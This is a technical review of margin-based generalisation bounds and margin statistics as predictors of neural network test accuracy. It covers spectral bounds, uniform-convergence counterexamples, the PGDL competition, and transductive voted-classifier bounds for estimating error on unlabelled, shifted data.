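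*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* counts how many directions the learned features effectively occupy in each layer. For five layers with ten directions each and 60,000 examples, its simplified formula gives a generalisation gap of about 130%, before constants. With one direction per layer, it gives 41%. Small counts may be realistic, since in the paper's experiments most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 compressed to nearly zero effective rank. However, computing the bound from the training data alone requires a condition that nobody has verified.

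### Normalisation and attention layers

The theorem in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* allows only fixed Lipschitz nonlinearities between the weight matrices, and most current networks include layers that fit this restriction poorly. The paper's experiments used AlexNet with batch normalisation switched off.

Batch normalisation is the easier case. It shifts and rescales each unit's output using averages collected during training. Once training ends, these averages are fixed, so one can fold the rescaling into the weights and compute the norms of the resulting weights. Units whose outputs varied little then get larger weights.

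Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, recomputes the mean and standard deviation for every input. Doubling the weights just before such a layer leaves its output almost unchanged, but it doubles the product of norms and therefore the complexity term. The norms of those weights are therefore a poor guide to the function the network computes. The layer can also greatly magnify differences when the entries of its input are nearly equal. Implementations usually add a constant such as $10^{-5}$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification to a factor of $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}}\approx316$. Two such layers would contribute a factor of 100,000 to the product.

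In an attention layer, each position in a sequence receives a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and the layer computes the weights from its inputs. A small change in the input changes these weights, and the effect on the output scales with the size of the vectors being averaged. The stretch factor therefore has no limit unless the size of the inputs is limited, so the 2017 theorem does not apply as it stands. Layer normalisation before the attention layer restores a limit, but one that depends on the norms of several weight matrices at once.

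Ledent and colleagues mention that separate norm-based bounds exist for transformers. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) gives a bound for residual networks with normalisation, and the norms appear in this bound only inside a logarithm. However, its leading term grows as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\sqrt{d/n}$ exceeds 1 whenever $d > n$.

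### Bounds that grow with the training set

For fixed weights, the complexity term shrinks as the sample grows, but training on more data produces different weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured the combined effect on fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They trained the networks one example at a time on MNIST subsets of various sizes, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. They then evaluated the 2017 bound and a closely related one at $\gamma=10$, so that the low-margin share was at most 1%.

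| Quantity | Growth with sample size $n$ | Effect of 16 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | falls to 0.30 of its value |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | at least $n^{0.4}$ | grows 3.0 times |
| Product of spectral norms | about $n$ | grows 16 times |
| Complexity terms of the two bounds | at least $n^{0.68}$ | grow 6.6 times |

The product of norms alone accounts for most of the problem. It grows in proportion to the number of training examples $n$, so it still grows as $\sqrt n$ after being divided by $\sqrt n$. By contrast, a crude parameter-counting bound would fall to a quarter of its value with 16 times as much data.

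Choosing a higher threshold did not help. Setting $\gamma$ to the median training margin makes the low-margin share 50%, and the complexity terms still grew as $n^{0.48}$. The bounds also grew at widths of 128 and 2,000 units. In a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were nearly flat, falling as $n^{-0.066}$ while the test error fell as $n^{-0.35}$.

Larger batches helped more. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$ and the test error as $n^{-0.44}$. At these rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the bounds to about 53% of their original value and the error to about 30%. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that larger batches make the updates less noisy, so the weights accumulate less irrelevant movement. But with the sample fixed at 16,384 examples, increasing the batch size reduced the bounds by a factor of about 100 while the test error rose slightly,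 so the bounds would have been a poor guide to choosing a batch size.

### Margins without a fixed scale

Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for an example with margin $m$. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.000045 at 10. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss by making its logits larger. In a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms, increasing every weight by 10% multiplies every margin by $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$ without changing any predictions.

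An operator who sets a threshold on predicted margins for one version of a model has to set it again for the next, even if both versions assign the same label to every input.

Dividing by the spectral complexity corrects for scale but makes margins depend on the size of the training set. In the MNIST experiment, the median raw margin grew at most as $n^{0.2}$. The complexity term evaluated at that margin grew as $n^{0.48}$, so the normalised median margin shrank as $n^{-0.48}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 16 times more data, raw margins would be up to 1.7 times larger and normalised margins 3.8 times smaller, although the network would make fewer mistakes. The normalisation that separated true from random labels on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't make margins comparable between networks trained on different amounts of data.

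### Higher margins on training inputs

The bounds may also be loose because training raises margins only on the training inputs, an effect Nagarajan and Kolter call pseudo-overfitting. Suppose a network has learned a simple, accurate boundary and then raises the correct logit by a large amount $\Delta$ in a tiny neighbourhood of each training input. No prediction changes, so the error stays low, but training margins now exceed margins on fresh inputs by $\Delta$.

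Raising the logits this way would make margin bounds based on Rademacher complexity uninformative. Such a bound must be at least as large as the difference between average training and test margins, divided by $\gamma$. If the raised logits account for most of the training margin, $\gamma$ can't be much larger than $\Delta$ without putting many training examples below the threshold, so the ratio stays near 1 however much data there is.

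On MNIST, the average training margin was higher than the average test margin, but the difference fell as $n^{-0.33}$ and was much smaller than 10 for large samples. The error fell somewhat faster than this difference, so pseudo-overfitting contributed slightly to the failure, but it could not explain why the bounds grow. Even a small difference matters for monitoring, because fresh source inputs will tend to have lower margins than the training inputs did. Held-out data therefore gives a better reference for normal margins than training data.

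### A good classifier with a near-vacuous bound

All of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, so shrinking the set of classifiers they cover can improve them. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink this set as far as possible, to only the classifiers that the training algorithm actually produces, and they can also exclude a share $\delta$ of all possible training sets as untypical. They then construct a problem in which even this bound is close to 100%, although the classifier is almost always right.

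Each input in the construction has a few signal coordinates, which determine whether its label is +1 or −1, and $D$ noise coordinates drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The squared length of the noise vector is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each training example. After training, its signal weights point in the right direction, and its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

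To see what happens, take 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, and look at the classifier's score in favour of the correct label:

- On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is wrong on about 4 inputs in 100,000.
- On a training input, the noise weights contain that input's own noise vector, which adds about 32. The score is about 36.
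- If we reverse the noise in a training input and keep its signal and label, the 32 becomes −32. The score is about −28, and the classifier is wrong.

Reversing the noise in the whole training set thus produces a second dataset on which the classifier makes only mistakes. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this second dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the first. Uniform convergence requires every classifier in the set to have similar errors on every typical dataset and on the full distribution. This classifier has an error of 100% on a typical dataset and nearly 0% on the full distribution, so the bound has to allow for a gap of nearly 100%. Discarding the datasets that cause the gap does not help, because one would have to discard a member of every such pair, or half of all datasets, and the theorem allows less than a quarter to be discarded.

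The usual margin bound for linear classifiers is no better. It is the length of the inputs times the length of the weight vector, divided by $\gamma\sqrt n$, which comes to about 0.94 here before constants. More data does not reduce it, because the weight vector's length also grows as $\sqrt n$.

The example has strong pseudo-overfitting, with scores of 36 on training inputs and about 4 on fresh ones, but the proof does not depend on this. To test for the same effect in a network, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as about $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a dataset as likely as the original. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset, even with about 65,000 points. They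 conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions rarely affect new inputs, but a uniform convergence bound has to allow for them.

The construction shows that uniform convergence can fail, but not that it fails for every network. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified the altered dataset perfectly and the argument no longer worked. Nagarajan and Kolter say their results do not rule out success for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. This is a substantial exception because many developers use weight decay. However, weight decay made little visible difference to the margins in the AlexNet experiments, so adding it may not make the bound work.

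### Bounds that are not vacuous

In the linear example, deleting the noise weights would leave a classifier with very few parameters and a small error bound, but that bound would not apply to the original classifier. Many non-vacuous bounds for deep networks have a similar limitation because they apply to a compressed or randomised version of the network.

PAC-Bayes compression bounds are the main example. They use a prior over networks, chosen before seeing the data, that gives more weight to networks with short descriptions. The less probable the trained network is under that prior, the larger the penalty. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this method to language models trained further on tasks whose answers a program can check. The penalty depends on the description length of the change from the pretrained weights, not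 on margins, and a tight bound requires restricting that change to a few parameters.

*Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, examined an earlier set of compression bounds with state-of-the-art tightness. Most of the numerical value of these bounds came from the compressed network's large training error, and the complexity penalty hardly changed with the size of the training set. Such a bound can be numerically informative without explaining why the original network generalises.

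Bazinet and colleagues obtain guarantees for the original network by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. If the surrogate is right on an input and the network agrees with it, the network is right too. The network's error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, and measuring disagreement takes only unlabelled inputs from the source. The following bounds hold with 99% probability and use no margins:

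| Method for bounding the surrogate's error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset for training, remainder for testing | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

These bounds are much tighter than the norm-based ones for the same networks, but the best row relies on an ordinary holdout for the surrogate. Testing the CIFAR-10 network directly on 10,000 labelled examples would give an upper limit of about 7.4% on its error at the same confidence. The approach also produced bounds below 50% for two language models, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

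Than and Phan report the largest-scale figures for unmodified networks. Their bound adds to the training error an amount that depends on how the training examples are distributed among 200 regions of the input space. For 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters, their best choice of regions gives bounds of about 30% to 46%. One vision transformer has a bound of 30.0% and a test error of 20.3%.

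This theorem, as stated, has a counterexample. Once the regions are fixed, the amount added to the training error doesn't depend on the network or the labels, and in that transformer's case it is 26.5 percentage points. A network that had memorised random labels for the same images would have zero training error and so a bound of 26.5%, but with 1,000 classes its true error would be about 99.9%. The theorem covers this network because it allows any dependence on the training data. The ImageNet figures can't be relied on as guarantees unless the theorem gains a condition that excludes memorisation. Bazinet and colleagues also found the bound nearly useless on smaller datasets, at 86.6% for MNIST and 90.6% for CIFAR-10, when random guessing has an error of 90% on both.

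*Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (Bernstein, 2023) also uses margins, but to choose among networks that fit the training data. PAC-Bayes bounds typically control the average error of a collection of networks, so a developer cannot use them to pick one member. Bernstein argues that as width and normalised margin go to infinity, the networks that fit the training data concentrate on a single classifier that approximates the collection's combined vote. Such a vote tends to be more accurate than a typical member, which is a reason to prefer wide networks with large normalised margins even when no useful bound on their error is available.

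## Training margins as predictors of test accuracy

Training margins that give a uselessly large bound might still indicate which of two networks will do better on new data, because a predictor only has to work for the kinds of networks people train, whereas a bound has to hold in the worst case. Researchers have tested this by training many networks and measuring how closely a summary of each network's training margins tracks its generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy.

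### A signature from several layers

The best-known early result came from Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*. Instead of comparing logits, they estimated how far the activations in a given layer would have to move before the network changed its prediction. Computing that distance exactly is intractable for a deep network, so they used a first-order approximation. If $x^l$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$, with $x^0$ the input itself, and $j$ is the strongest rival of the true class $y$, the distance is

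$$d_l=\frac{z_y-z_j}{\left\|\nabla_{x^l}z_y-\nabla_{x^l}z_j\right\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary margin, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the margin changes as the activations move. A lesion image with a margin of 2 and a rate of 4 is at a distance of about 0.5 from the boundary. Later papers call this distance an input margin at layer 0 and a hidden margin at later layers. They call the plain logit gap an output margin.

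The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Compute the distance at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers, for every training example that the network classifies correctly.
2. Divide by the spread of the activations in that layer, which is the square root of their summed variances over the training set. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves a ReLU network's predictions unchanged but makes the hidden distances ten times larger. The spread also grows tenfold, so the ratio stays the same.
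3. Summarise each layer's distances by the median, the two quartiles and two "fences", which mark the ends of the ordinary range in a box plot. Four layers give 20 numbers.
4. Take logarithms and fit a linear formula for the generalisation gap, using networks whose gap is already known.

Jiang and colleagues fitted the formula to nine-tenths of a pool of networks and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth they held out. The networks differed in settings such as width, weight decay and data augmentation. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the gap that the formula accounts for.

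| Pool of networks | Range of gaps | $R^2$ on the pool, adjusted for the number of inputs | $R^2$ on held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 1 to 35 points | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 216 residual networks, CIFAR-10 | 6 to 13.5 points | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 324 residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 1 to 75 points | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On the first pool, spectrally normalised output margins reached only 0.70 on held-out networks. Using several layers helped most with the CIFAR-10 residual networks, where the best single layer reached 0.33, compared with 0.81 for several layers together. Dividing by the spread mattered less, and without it the held-out figures fell to 0.86, 0.74 and 0.94.

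The fitted coefficients suggest that the formula depends more on the shape of the distribution than on its overall scale. For the input layer in the first pool, the coefficients are −1.60 for the median, 2.41 for the upper quartile and −1.29 for the upper fence, and all five sum to −0.02. If the logarithms are natural and the gap is a fraction, doubling every input distance would lower the predicted gap by 1.6 percentage points, while raising the upper quartile alone by 1% would increase it by 2.4 points. The quartiles normally move together, so the formula can work well on networks like those in the pool, but an unusual distribution could easily make its predictions inaccurate.

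A single formula fitted to all three pools together also reached 0.93 on held-out networks. Because the fit used networks from every pool, this result does not show that the coefficients would apply to a new dataset.

### Ten thousand networks and forty measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) objected in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that the 2018 pools did not vary in depth and mixed networks with very different training errors. Training loss can predict the generalization gap on its own if it varies, so they trained every network until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three choices for each of seven settings. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000.

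They compared 40 measures by rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the networks in the same order as their gaps, −1 if it reverses the order and 0 if the two are unrelated. If there are no ties, a measure with correlation $\tau$ orders a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs of networks correctly. Their margin measure is $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the 10th percentile of the output margins on the training set. The last three columns give the average correlation when only one setting changes.

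| Measure | All networks | Depth | Dropout | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse output margin | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 | −0.21 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

The path norm combines the squared weights along every path through the network, and sharpness measures how small a change to the weights is enough to reduce training accuracy.

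The inverse margin orders 56% of all pairs correctly, only slightly better than chance. It does well when the networks differ in depth but is usually wrong when they differ in dropout, which switches off random units during training. Networks with more dropout tended to have smaller margins and generalise better. The spectral bound, which includes margins, orders about 77% of pairs incorrectly.

Fixing the training loss makes this a hard test for output margins, because the networks can then differ little in their overall margin level. If every example in a two-class problem has a loss of 0.01, every margin is about 4.6. The networks could still differ in how their margins were distributed around such a value. The test is a fair way to measure what margins add to the training loss as a predictor, and this particular measure adds very little. This finding does not directly contradict the 2018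 result, which used 20 statistics from four layers.

### The search for a measure that never fails

An average correlation can hide settings in which a measure is always wrong. Suppose a measure correctly predicts which of two networks is better in 95 of 100 experimental settings and is wrong in the other five. Its average error is 5%, but it would mislead a developer working in one of those five settings every time.

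Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked for such failures in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* by comparing pairs of networks that differed in one respect: learning rate, width, depth, training-set size or dataset. They trained ten networks per configuration from different random starting points and discarded comparisons in which the generalization gaps were too close to tell apart. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained. Across about 1.6 million pairs, each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it picked the wrong network every time.

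Most measures responded correctly to a larger training set, but on CIFAR-10 none did much better than chance on average when depth changed. Several had done well on depth in the 2019 study. Dziugaite and colleagues note that most of the earlier networks used dropout, whereas theirs did not. How well the inverse margin ranks networks by depth may therefore depend on the developer's other settings.

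### The PGDL competition and constrained margins

The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL) competition took place at NeurIPS 2020. Entrants received trained networks and their training data and had to rank the networks by generalisation gap. The benchmark has 550 networks in eight tasks, four of which the organisers kept back for final scoring.

The winning entry combined a measure of how well the classes cluster inside the network with accuracy on blends of pairs of training images, rather than using margins. It scored 22.9 on the held-out tasks, while the same team's two margin-based methods scored 13.9 and 9.3. The score measures how much information a method adds about the gap between training and test accuracy, beyond what the training settings provide.

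A later margin method did better, scoring 27.0 on the held-out tasks. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, observed that the nearest boundary often lies in an irrelevant direction. In handwritten digits, for example, the border pixels are always black. Brightening them slightly may change a network's prediction, but that distance matters little for real digits, which never vary in this way. The researchers therefore searched for the boundary only along the few directions in which the training images vary most, found by principal component analysis. They used three to eight directions per dataset and averaged the resulting distance, called the constrained margin, over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

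In the doctoral thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) also refitted the 2018 formula to each PGDL task. The table combines both sets of results. A negative $R^2$ means the formula did worse on held-out networks than always predicting their average. The last three columns are rank correlations between the average margin and test accuracy.

| Dataset | Networks | Hidden signature, 5 statistics per layer ($R^2$) | Hidden signature, 2 per layer ($R^2$) | Input margin | First hidden layer | Constrained margin |
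|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 64 | −0.85 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Flowers | 96 | 0.69 | 0.72 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Pets | 48 | −0.27 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 64 | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
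| CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The 2018 formula works well on the first three tasks and poorly on several others. Overfitting explains part of the poor performance. On the last task, the full version that includes the input layer fits 20 coefficients to about 21 networks, and its $R^2$ on the remaining networks averages about −2,200. With only two statistics per layer, its $R^2$ reaches 0.80. Pets and Fashion-MNIST remain difficult even with fewer statistics. Mouton attributes this to the small differences in test accuracy among the networks trained on each of these tasks.

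Constrained margins have the highest average correlation, 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the first hidden layer and 0.24 for ordinary input margins. Their main weakness is in comparing networks of different depths. On the first task, networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six fall on separate lines relating margin to accuracy, so the same average margin corresponds to different accuracies at the two depths.

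### Noisy examples and misleading normalisation

An average margin also depends on what is in the training set. Mouton corrupted some of the training data for networks of different sizes. Wrongly labelled examples had small margins and reduced the margins of clean examples, which is consistent with the harm that wrong labels do to generalisation. Images with added Gaussian noise also had small margins but affected the margins of clean examples much less. A low average caused by noisy images would therefore be a misleading sign of poor generalisation.

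Dividing hidden margins by the spread of activations corrects for a layer's scale, but it may not make layers of different widths comparable. In networks trained on MNIST digits, average input margins rose as the hidden layer became wider, but normalised hidden margins fell. Most of this fall disappeared when Mouton removed the normalisation.

### Do larger margins cause better generalisation?

If larger margins cause better generalisation, then increasing them relative to the network's scale should improve test accuracy.

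In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) trained 100 networks to tell cars from birds, changing only the scale of the random initial weights. They divided each network's margins by the product of its layer norms, sorted them and measured the area under the resulting curve. Networks with a larger area had lower test error. Differences in architecture or training settings cannot explain this result, but the initial scale may affect margins and test error separately. The 2019 study describes this risk in experiments that vary only one setting.

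Mouton and colleagues describe earlier work that trained networks with a loss designed to increase margins at the input and hidden layers. The margins grew, but test accuracy did not improve significantly. They also cite evidence that training on deliberately perturbed images, which increases input margins, can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. These results do not refute Bernstein's argument for large normalised margins, because it concerns the limit of very wide networks. They do suggest that increasing margins is not a reliable way to improve accuracy, even though margins can predict accuracy among networks trained in the usual ways.

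### How stable the inverse margin is

A useful measure should also stay about the same when a change in training leaves test error unchanged. *Position* tested this in 2025 on two image datasets and three architectures, varying the learning rate, optimiser, stopping rule and random seed. It reports the typical ratio between two networks' values of each measure, for pairs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point.

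The inverse margin was among the more stable measures, with a typical ratio of about 1.23, compared with 2.9 for the path norm and about $10^{28}$ for the product of spectral norms. It also dropped quickly during training and then levelled off with both optimisers, while several norm-based measures kept growing with Adam.

The inverse margin did not always track test accuracy, however. When a residual network was trained on increasingly large sets of CIFAR-10 images, raising Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 made the inverse margin stall partway through its decline, but the accuracy curve had no corresponding kink. A 20% difference in margin between two networks is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate.

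Stability alone does not make a measure informative. The number of parameters was perfectly stable in the same tests, but in the 2019 study it correlated negatively with the generalisation gap. Half of the stopping rules ended training at a fixed cross-entropy loss, which limits how far output margins can differ and may also have helped the inverse margin.

### From comparing networks to monitoring one

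All of these studies vary the network and hold the data distribution fixed, whereas monitoring requires estimating how one network's accuracy changes with the data. Training margins, like the margin bounds, do not depend on the deployment inputs. If the 2018 formula predicts a gap of 10 points for a network with 100% training accuracy, its estimate is 90% accuracy for every batch the network receives.

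All the margin results above concern test data from the source distribution, and Mouton's thesis explicitly excludes data from other distributions. The correlations therefore give no direct evidence about accuracy under shift.

The method also requires a lot of labelled data. An operator needs the labelled training examples and, to fit the formula, a pool of other networks whose test accuracy is known. For a developer who has both, a small holdout may be just as good. An $R^2$ of 0.90 leaves a typical error of about a third of the standard deviation of the gaps, or 2.5 points if that standard deviation is 8 points. Counting mistakes on about 250 labelled source examples gives the same precision when the error rate is 20%.

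An operator could instead compute the signature on new inputs by using the predicted class in place of the true one, but every confident error would then count as a correct prediction with a large margin.

It is also unclear how to scale the distances to the boundary. Consider a ReLU network without bias terms, and suppose a new camera halves every pixel value. This halves every logit and the distances at every layer, but changes no predictions. If the operator divides the distances by the spread of activations on the training set, the normalised distances also halve. With the coefficients from the first 2018 pool, the predicted gap then rises by about 5.6 points, although accuracy is unchanged. Dividing by the spread in the new batch avoids this false alarm, but it also hides any harmful change that shrinks distances and activations together.

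Even with labels and the right scale, coefficients fitted across networks may not describe how one network's accuracy changes between datasets. Constrained margins require different fitted lines for two-layer and six-layer networks even on the same data, and there is no reason to expect either line to apply when the data change.

In these studies, the whole margin distribution is more informative than a single low percentile, so a monitor should keep more than one summary of it. Margins also need a reference scale, such as the model's own margins on held-out source data. To turn a departure from that reference into an accuracy estimate, an operator would have to reverse the design of these studies by keeping the model fixed and measuring its accuracy on many labelled datasets. The operator should set aside some of those datasets to test the fitted relation between margins and accuracy, and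 they should include the kinds of shift expected in deployment.

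## Computing the error rate from unlabelled margins

Two methods compute an error figure from a single unlabelled batch, each with a proof that the figure is correct if its assumptions hold. Many error rates are consistent with the same margins, so both methods need further information. A transductive bound limits the error over one given set of unlabelled inputs. It applies to classifiers that decide by vote and uses the average error of the voters. A mixture estimate applies to two-class scores. It uses the class frequencies and assumes that the scores within each class are normally distributed.

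### Voter error and vote margins

In *A Transductive Bound for the Voted Classifier*, Amini, Laviolette and Usunier (2008) study weighted votes between two classes, such as AdaBoost's. When the weights sum to one, the predicted margin $\hat m(x)$ is the winning label's total weight minus the losing label's. If voters with 60% of the weight call a payment fraudulent and the rest call it legitimate, the margin is 0.2.

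The bound also needs the average voter error $g$. This is the chance of a mistake if one voter, drawn at random with probability equal to its weight, classifies a random input from the batch. To see how $g$ relates to the error of the vote, consider a single input. The losing side has a weight of $(1-\hat m)/2$ and the winning side $(1+\hat m)/2$. If the vote is right, the losing side is wrong, so the voter error on this input is $(1-\hat m)/2$. If the vote is wrong, the voter error is $(1+\hat m)/2$, which is larger by exactly $\hat m$. Averaging over the batch gives

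$$g=\frac{1-\bar m}{2}+\sum_i b_i\,\hat m_i ,$$

where $\bar m$ is the mean predicted margin and $b_i$ is the share of the batch that has margin $\hat m_i$ and that the vote gets wrong.

The first term is the voter error that would remain if the vote were always right, because voters who disagree cannot all be correct. An operator can compute it without labels. The rest of the voter error, $K=g-(1-\bar m)/2$, comes from inputs the vote gets wrong, each contributing in proportion to its margin. $K$ therefore constrains the vote's mistakes, and a mistake at margin 0.8 accounts for four times as much of it as a mistake at margin 0.2.

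### Placing the errors on the smallest margins

The bound is the largest error rate that this budget allows. Let $q_i$ be the share of the batch with margin $\hat m_i$, and let $b_i$ be the share that has this margin and is misclassified. The bound is then the maximum of $\sum_i b_i$ subject to $0\le b_i\le q_i$ and $\sum_i b_i\hat m_i\le K$. Placing errors on the smallest margins first solves this linear program, because moving an error from a larger margin to a smaller one frees budget for more errors.

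Suppose 30% of the inputs have a margin of 0.2 and 70% have a margin of 0.8. The mean margin is 0.62, so the unavoidable voter error is $(1-0.62)/2=19\%$.

- If the average voter error is 22%, the budget is 0.03. Spending it all at margin 0.2 allows errors on $0.03/0.2=15\%$ of the batch.
- If the average voter error is 30%, the budget is 0.11. Getting every low-margin input wrong uses 0.06, and the remaining 0.05 allows errors on another $0.05/0.8=6.25\%$. The bound is 36.25%.

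If the voter error is known exactly, the same equation gives a lower bound on the error rate, found by placing errors on the largest margins first. With a voter error of 22%, at least $0.03/0.8=3.75\%$ of the predictions are wrong, and with 30%, at least 13.75%. An upper limit on the voter error gives no lower bound, because the true budget might be zero.

Amini and colleagues also write the solution as a formula. With $[a]_+$ for the larger of $a$ and 0, and $M(\theta)$ for the total margin of inputs below $\theta$ divided by the number of inputs in the batch,

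$$\mathrm{err}\;\le\;\min_{0<\theta\le1}\left\{P\left[\hat m<\theta\right]+\frac{1}{\theta}\left[K-M(\theta)\right]_+\right\}.$$

The operator counts the low-margin inputs and adds an allowance for confident errors, as in the simple bound on target error from the first section, but here the allowance comes from the voter error. Amini and colleagues also bound the rate of confident errors separately, by assigning the whole budget to inputs above the threshold. In the example, mistakes at margin 0.8 affect at most 3.75% of the batch when the voter error is 22%, and at most 13.75% when it is 30%.

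### How tight the bound is

The simplest alternative is to double the voter error $g$, which gives an upper bound because at least half the voters must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. Another is the C-bound, $1 - (\mathbb{E}[M])^2/\mathbb{E}[M^2]$, where $M$ is the true margin. For two classes, $\mathbb{E}[M^2]$ can be computed without labels, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is $1-2g$. *Multi-class Probabilistic Bounds for Self-learning* (Feofanov, Devijver and Amini, 2021) extends the C-bound to imperfect labels.

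*When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) gives a bound for "competent" ensembles based on the rate at which two randomly drawn voters disagree, which is 27% in the example. With two classes, competence means that among inputs with margins up to any given level, the vote is right at least as often as it is wrong. Adding this condition to the linear program prevents it from placing errors on more than half of the low-margin inputs.

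| Upper bound on the error of the vote | Voter error 22% | Voter error 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the voter error | 44% | 60% |
| C-bound | 31.8% | 65.2% |
| Linear program | 15% | 36.25% |
| Disagreement bound, competent ensembles only | 17% | 30% |
| Linear program with competence added | 15% | 25% |

The linear program is never looser than the first two bounds because it finds the exact maximum error rate for the given margins and voter error. Assuming competence can tighten the bound further, but an operator without labels cannot check that a vote is competent on the target.

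Amini and colleagues prove that their bound is close to the true error if the mistakes concentrate at low margins. The precise condition is demanding, because the vote must misclassify at least a share $C$ of the inputs below any margin at which it makes mistakes. If $g$ is exact, the bound is then at most the true error divided by $C$. When margins vary continuously and the vote is right on at least half of the low-margin inputs, $C$ is at most 0.5, so the theorem allows the bound to be twice the true error.

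### Voter error on the target

The linear program works for a batch from any distribution, provided that $g$ is the voter error on that batch. In practice, $g$ comes from labelled data. Amini and colleagues use a theorem that bounds $g$ with high probability when the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, but a shift breaks this condition.

Suppose an operator measures a voter error of 22% on the source, and it rises to 30% on the target while the margins stay the same. Still using 22%, the operator reports an upper bound of 15%, but the true error is between 13.75% and 36.25%. A small mistake in the voter error $g$ can change the bound a lot because the program divides by the margins. Between voter errors of 19% and 25%, each extra percentage point raises the bound by five points. Above 25%, each extra point raises it by 1.25 points, because the program has already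 counted every low-margin input as an error.

An operator can detect some increases in voter error without labels. If the voters were wrong 12% of the time on the source, and their disagreement on the target implies an error rate of at least 19%, their error rate has risen, unless the difference is due to sampling error. The check fails when the voters make the same new mistakes, because their disagreement may then stay constant or fall.

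The equation also applies to a single two-class network if we treat the network as drawing its answer at random from its softmax probabilities. The vote margin is then the larger probability minus the smaller, and $g$ is the average probability given to the wrong class. For the 1,000 inputs with logit margins of 4 and 1 in the first section, $g$ is 14.5% under labelling A and 40.4% under labelling B. From these values, the linear program gives upper bounds on the error of 11.1% and 47.8%, against true errors of 10% and 40%. Knowing $g$ in addition to the margins is therefore enough to distinguish the two labellings. But an operator who measured $g$ as 14.5% on the source and then used that value under labelling B would report an error of at most 11.1%, when the true error was 40%.

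Amini and colleagues used the bound for self-learning, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled inputs on which its margin is high and then trains on them. They needed the bound only to choose the margin threshold, and the published experiments do not test it as an error estimate. They set $g$ to 50%, which they describe as its worst value. This would give a bound of 61.25% in the worked example. The thresholds were still useful. With ten labelled examples of handwritten digits, the error on unlabelled inputs averaged 14.9%, compared with 20.1% for self-learning with a fixed threshold. Under shift, however, 50% is not the worst case, because voters can be wrong more than half the time if the labels have changed.

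### One constraint per classifier

The average error rate doesn't show which classifiers are reliable, so a bound based on it alone can be loose. Suppose that three classifiers with equal weight all agree on 70% of the inputs, and that on the other 30% the first classifier disagrees with the other two. Their error rates are at most 30%, 5% and 5%, which average 13.3%. Given only this average, the linear program bounds the error of the majority vote at 10%. But the vote always matches the second and third classifiers, so its error is at most 5%.

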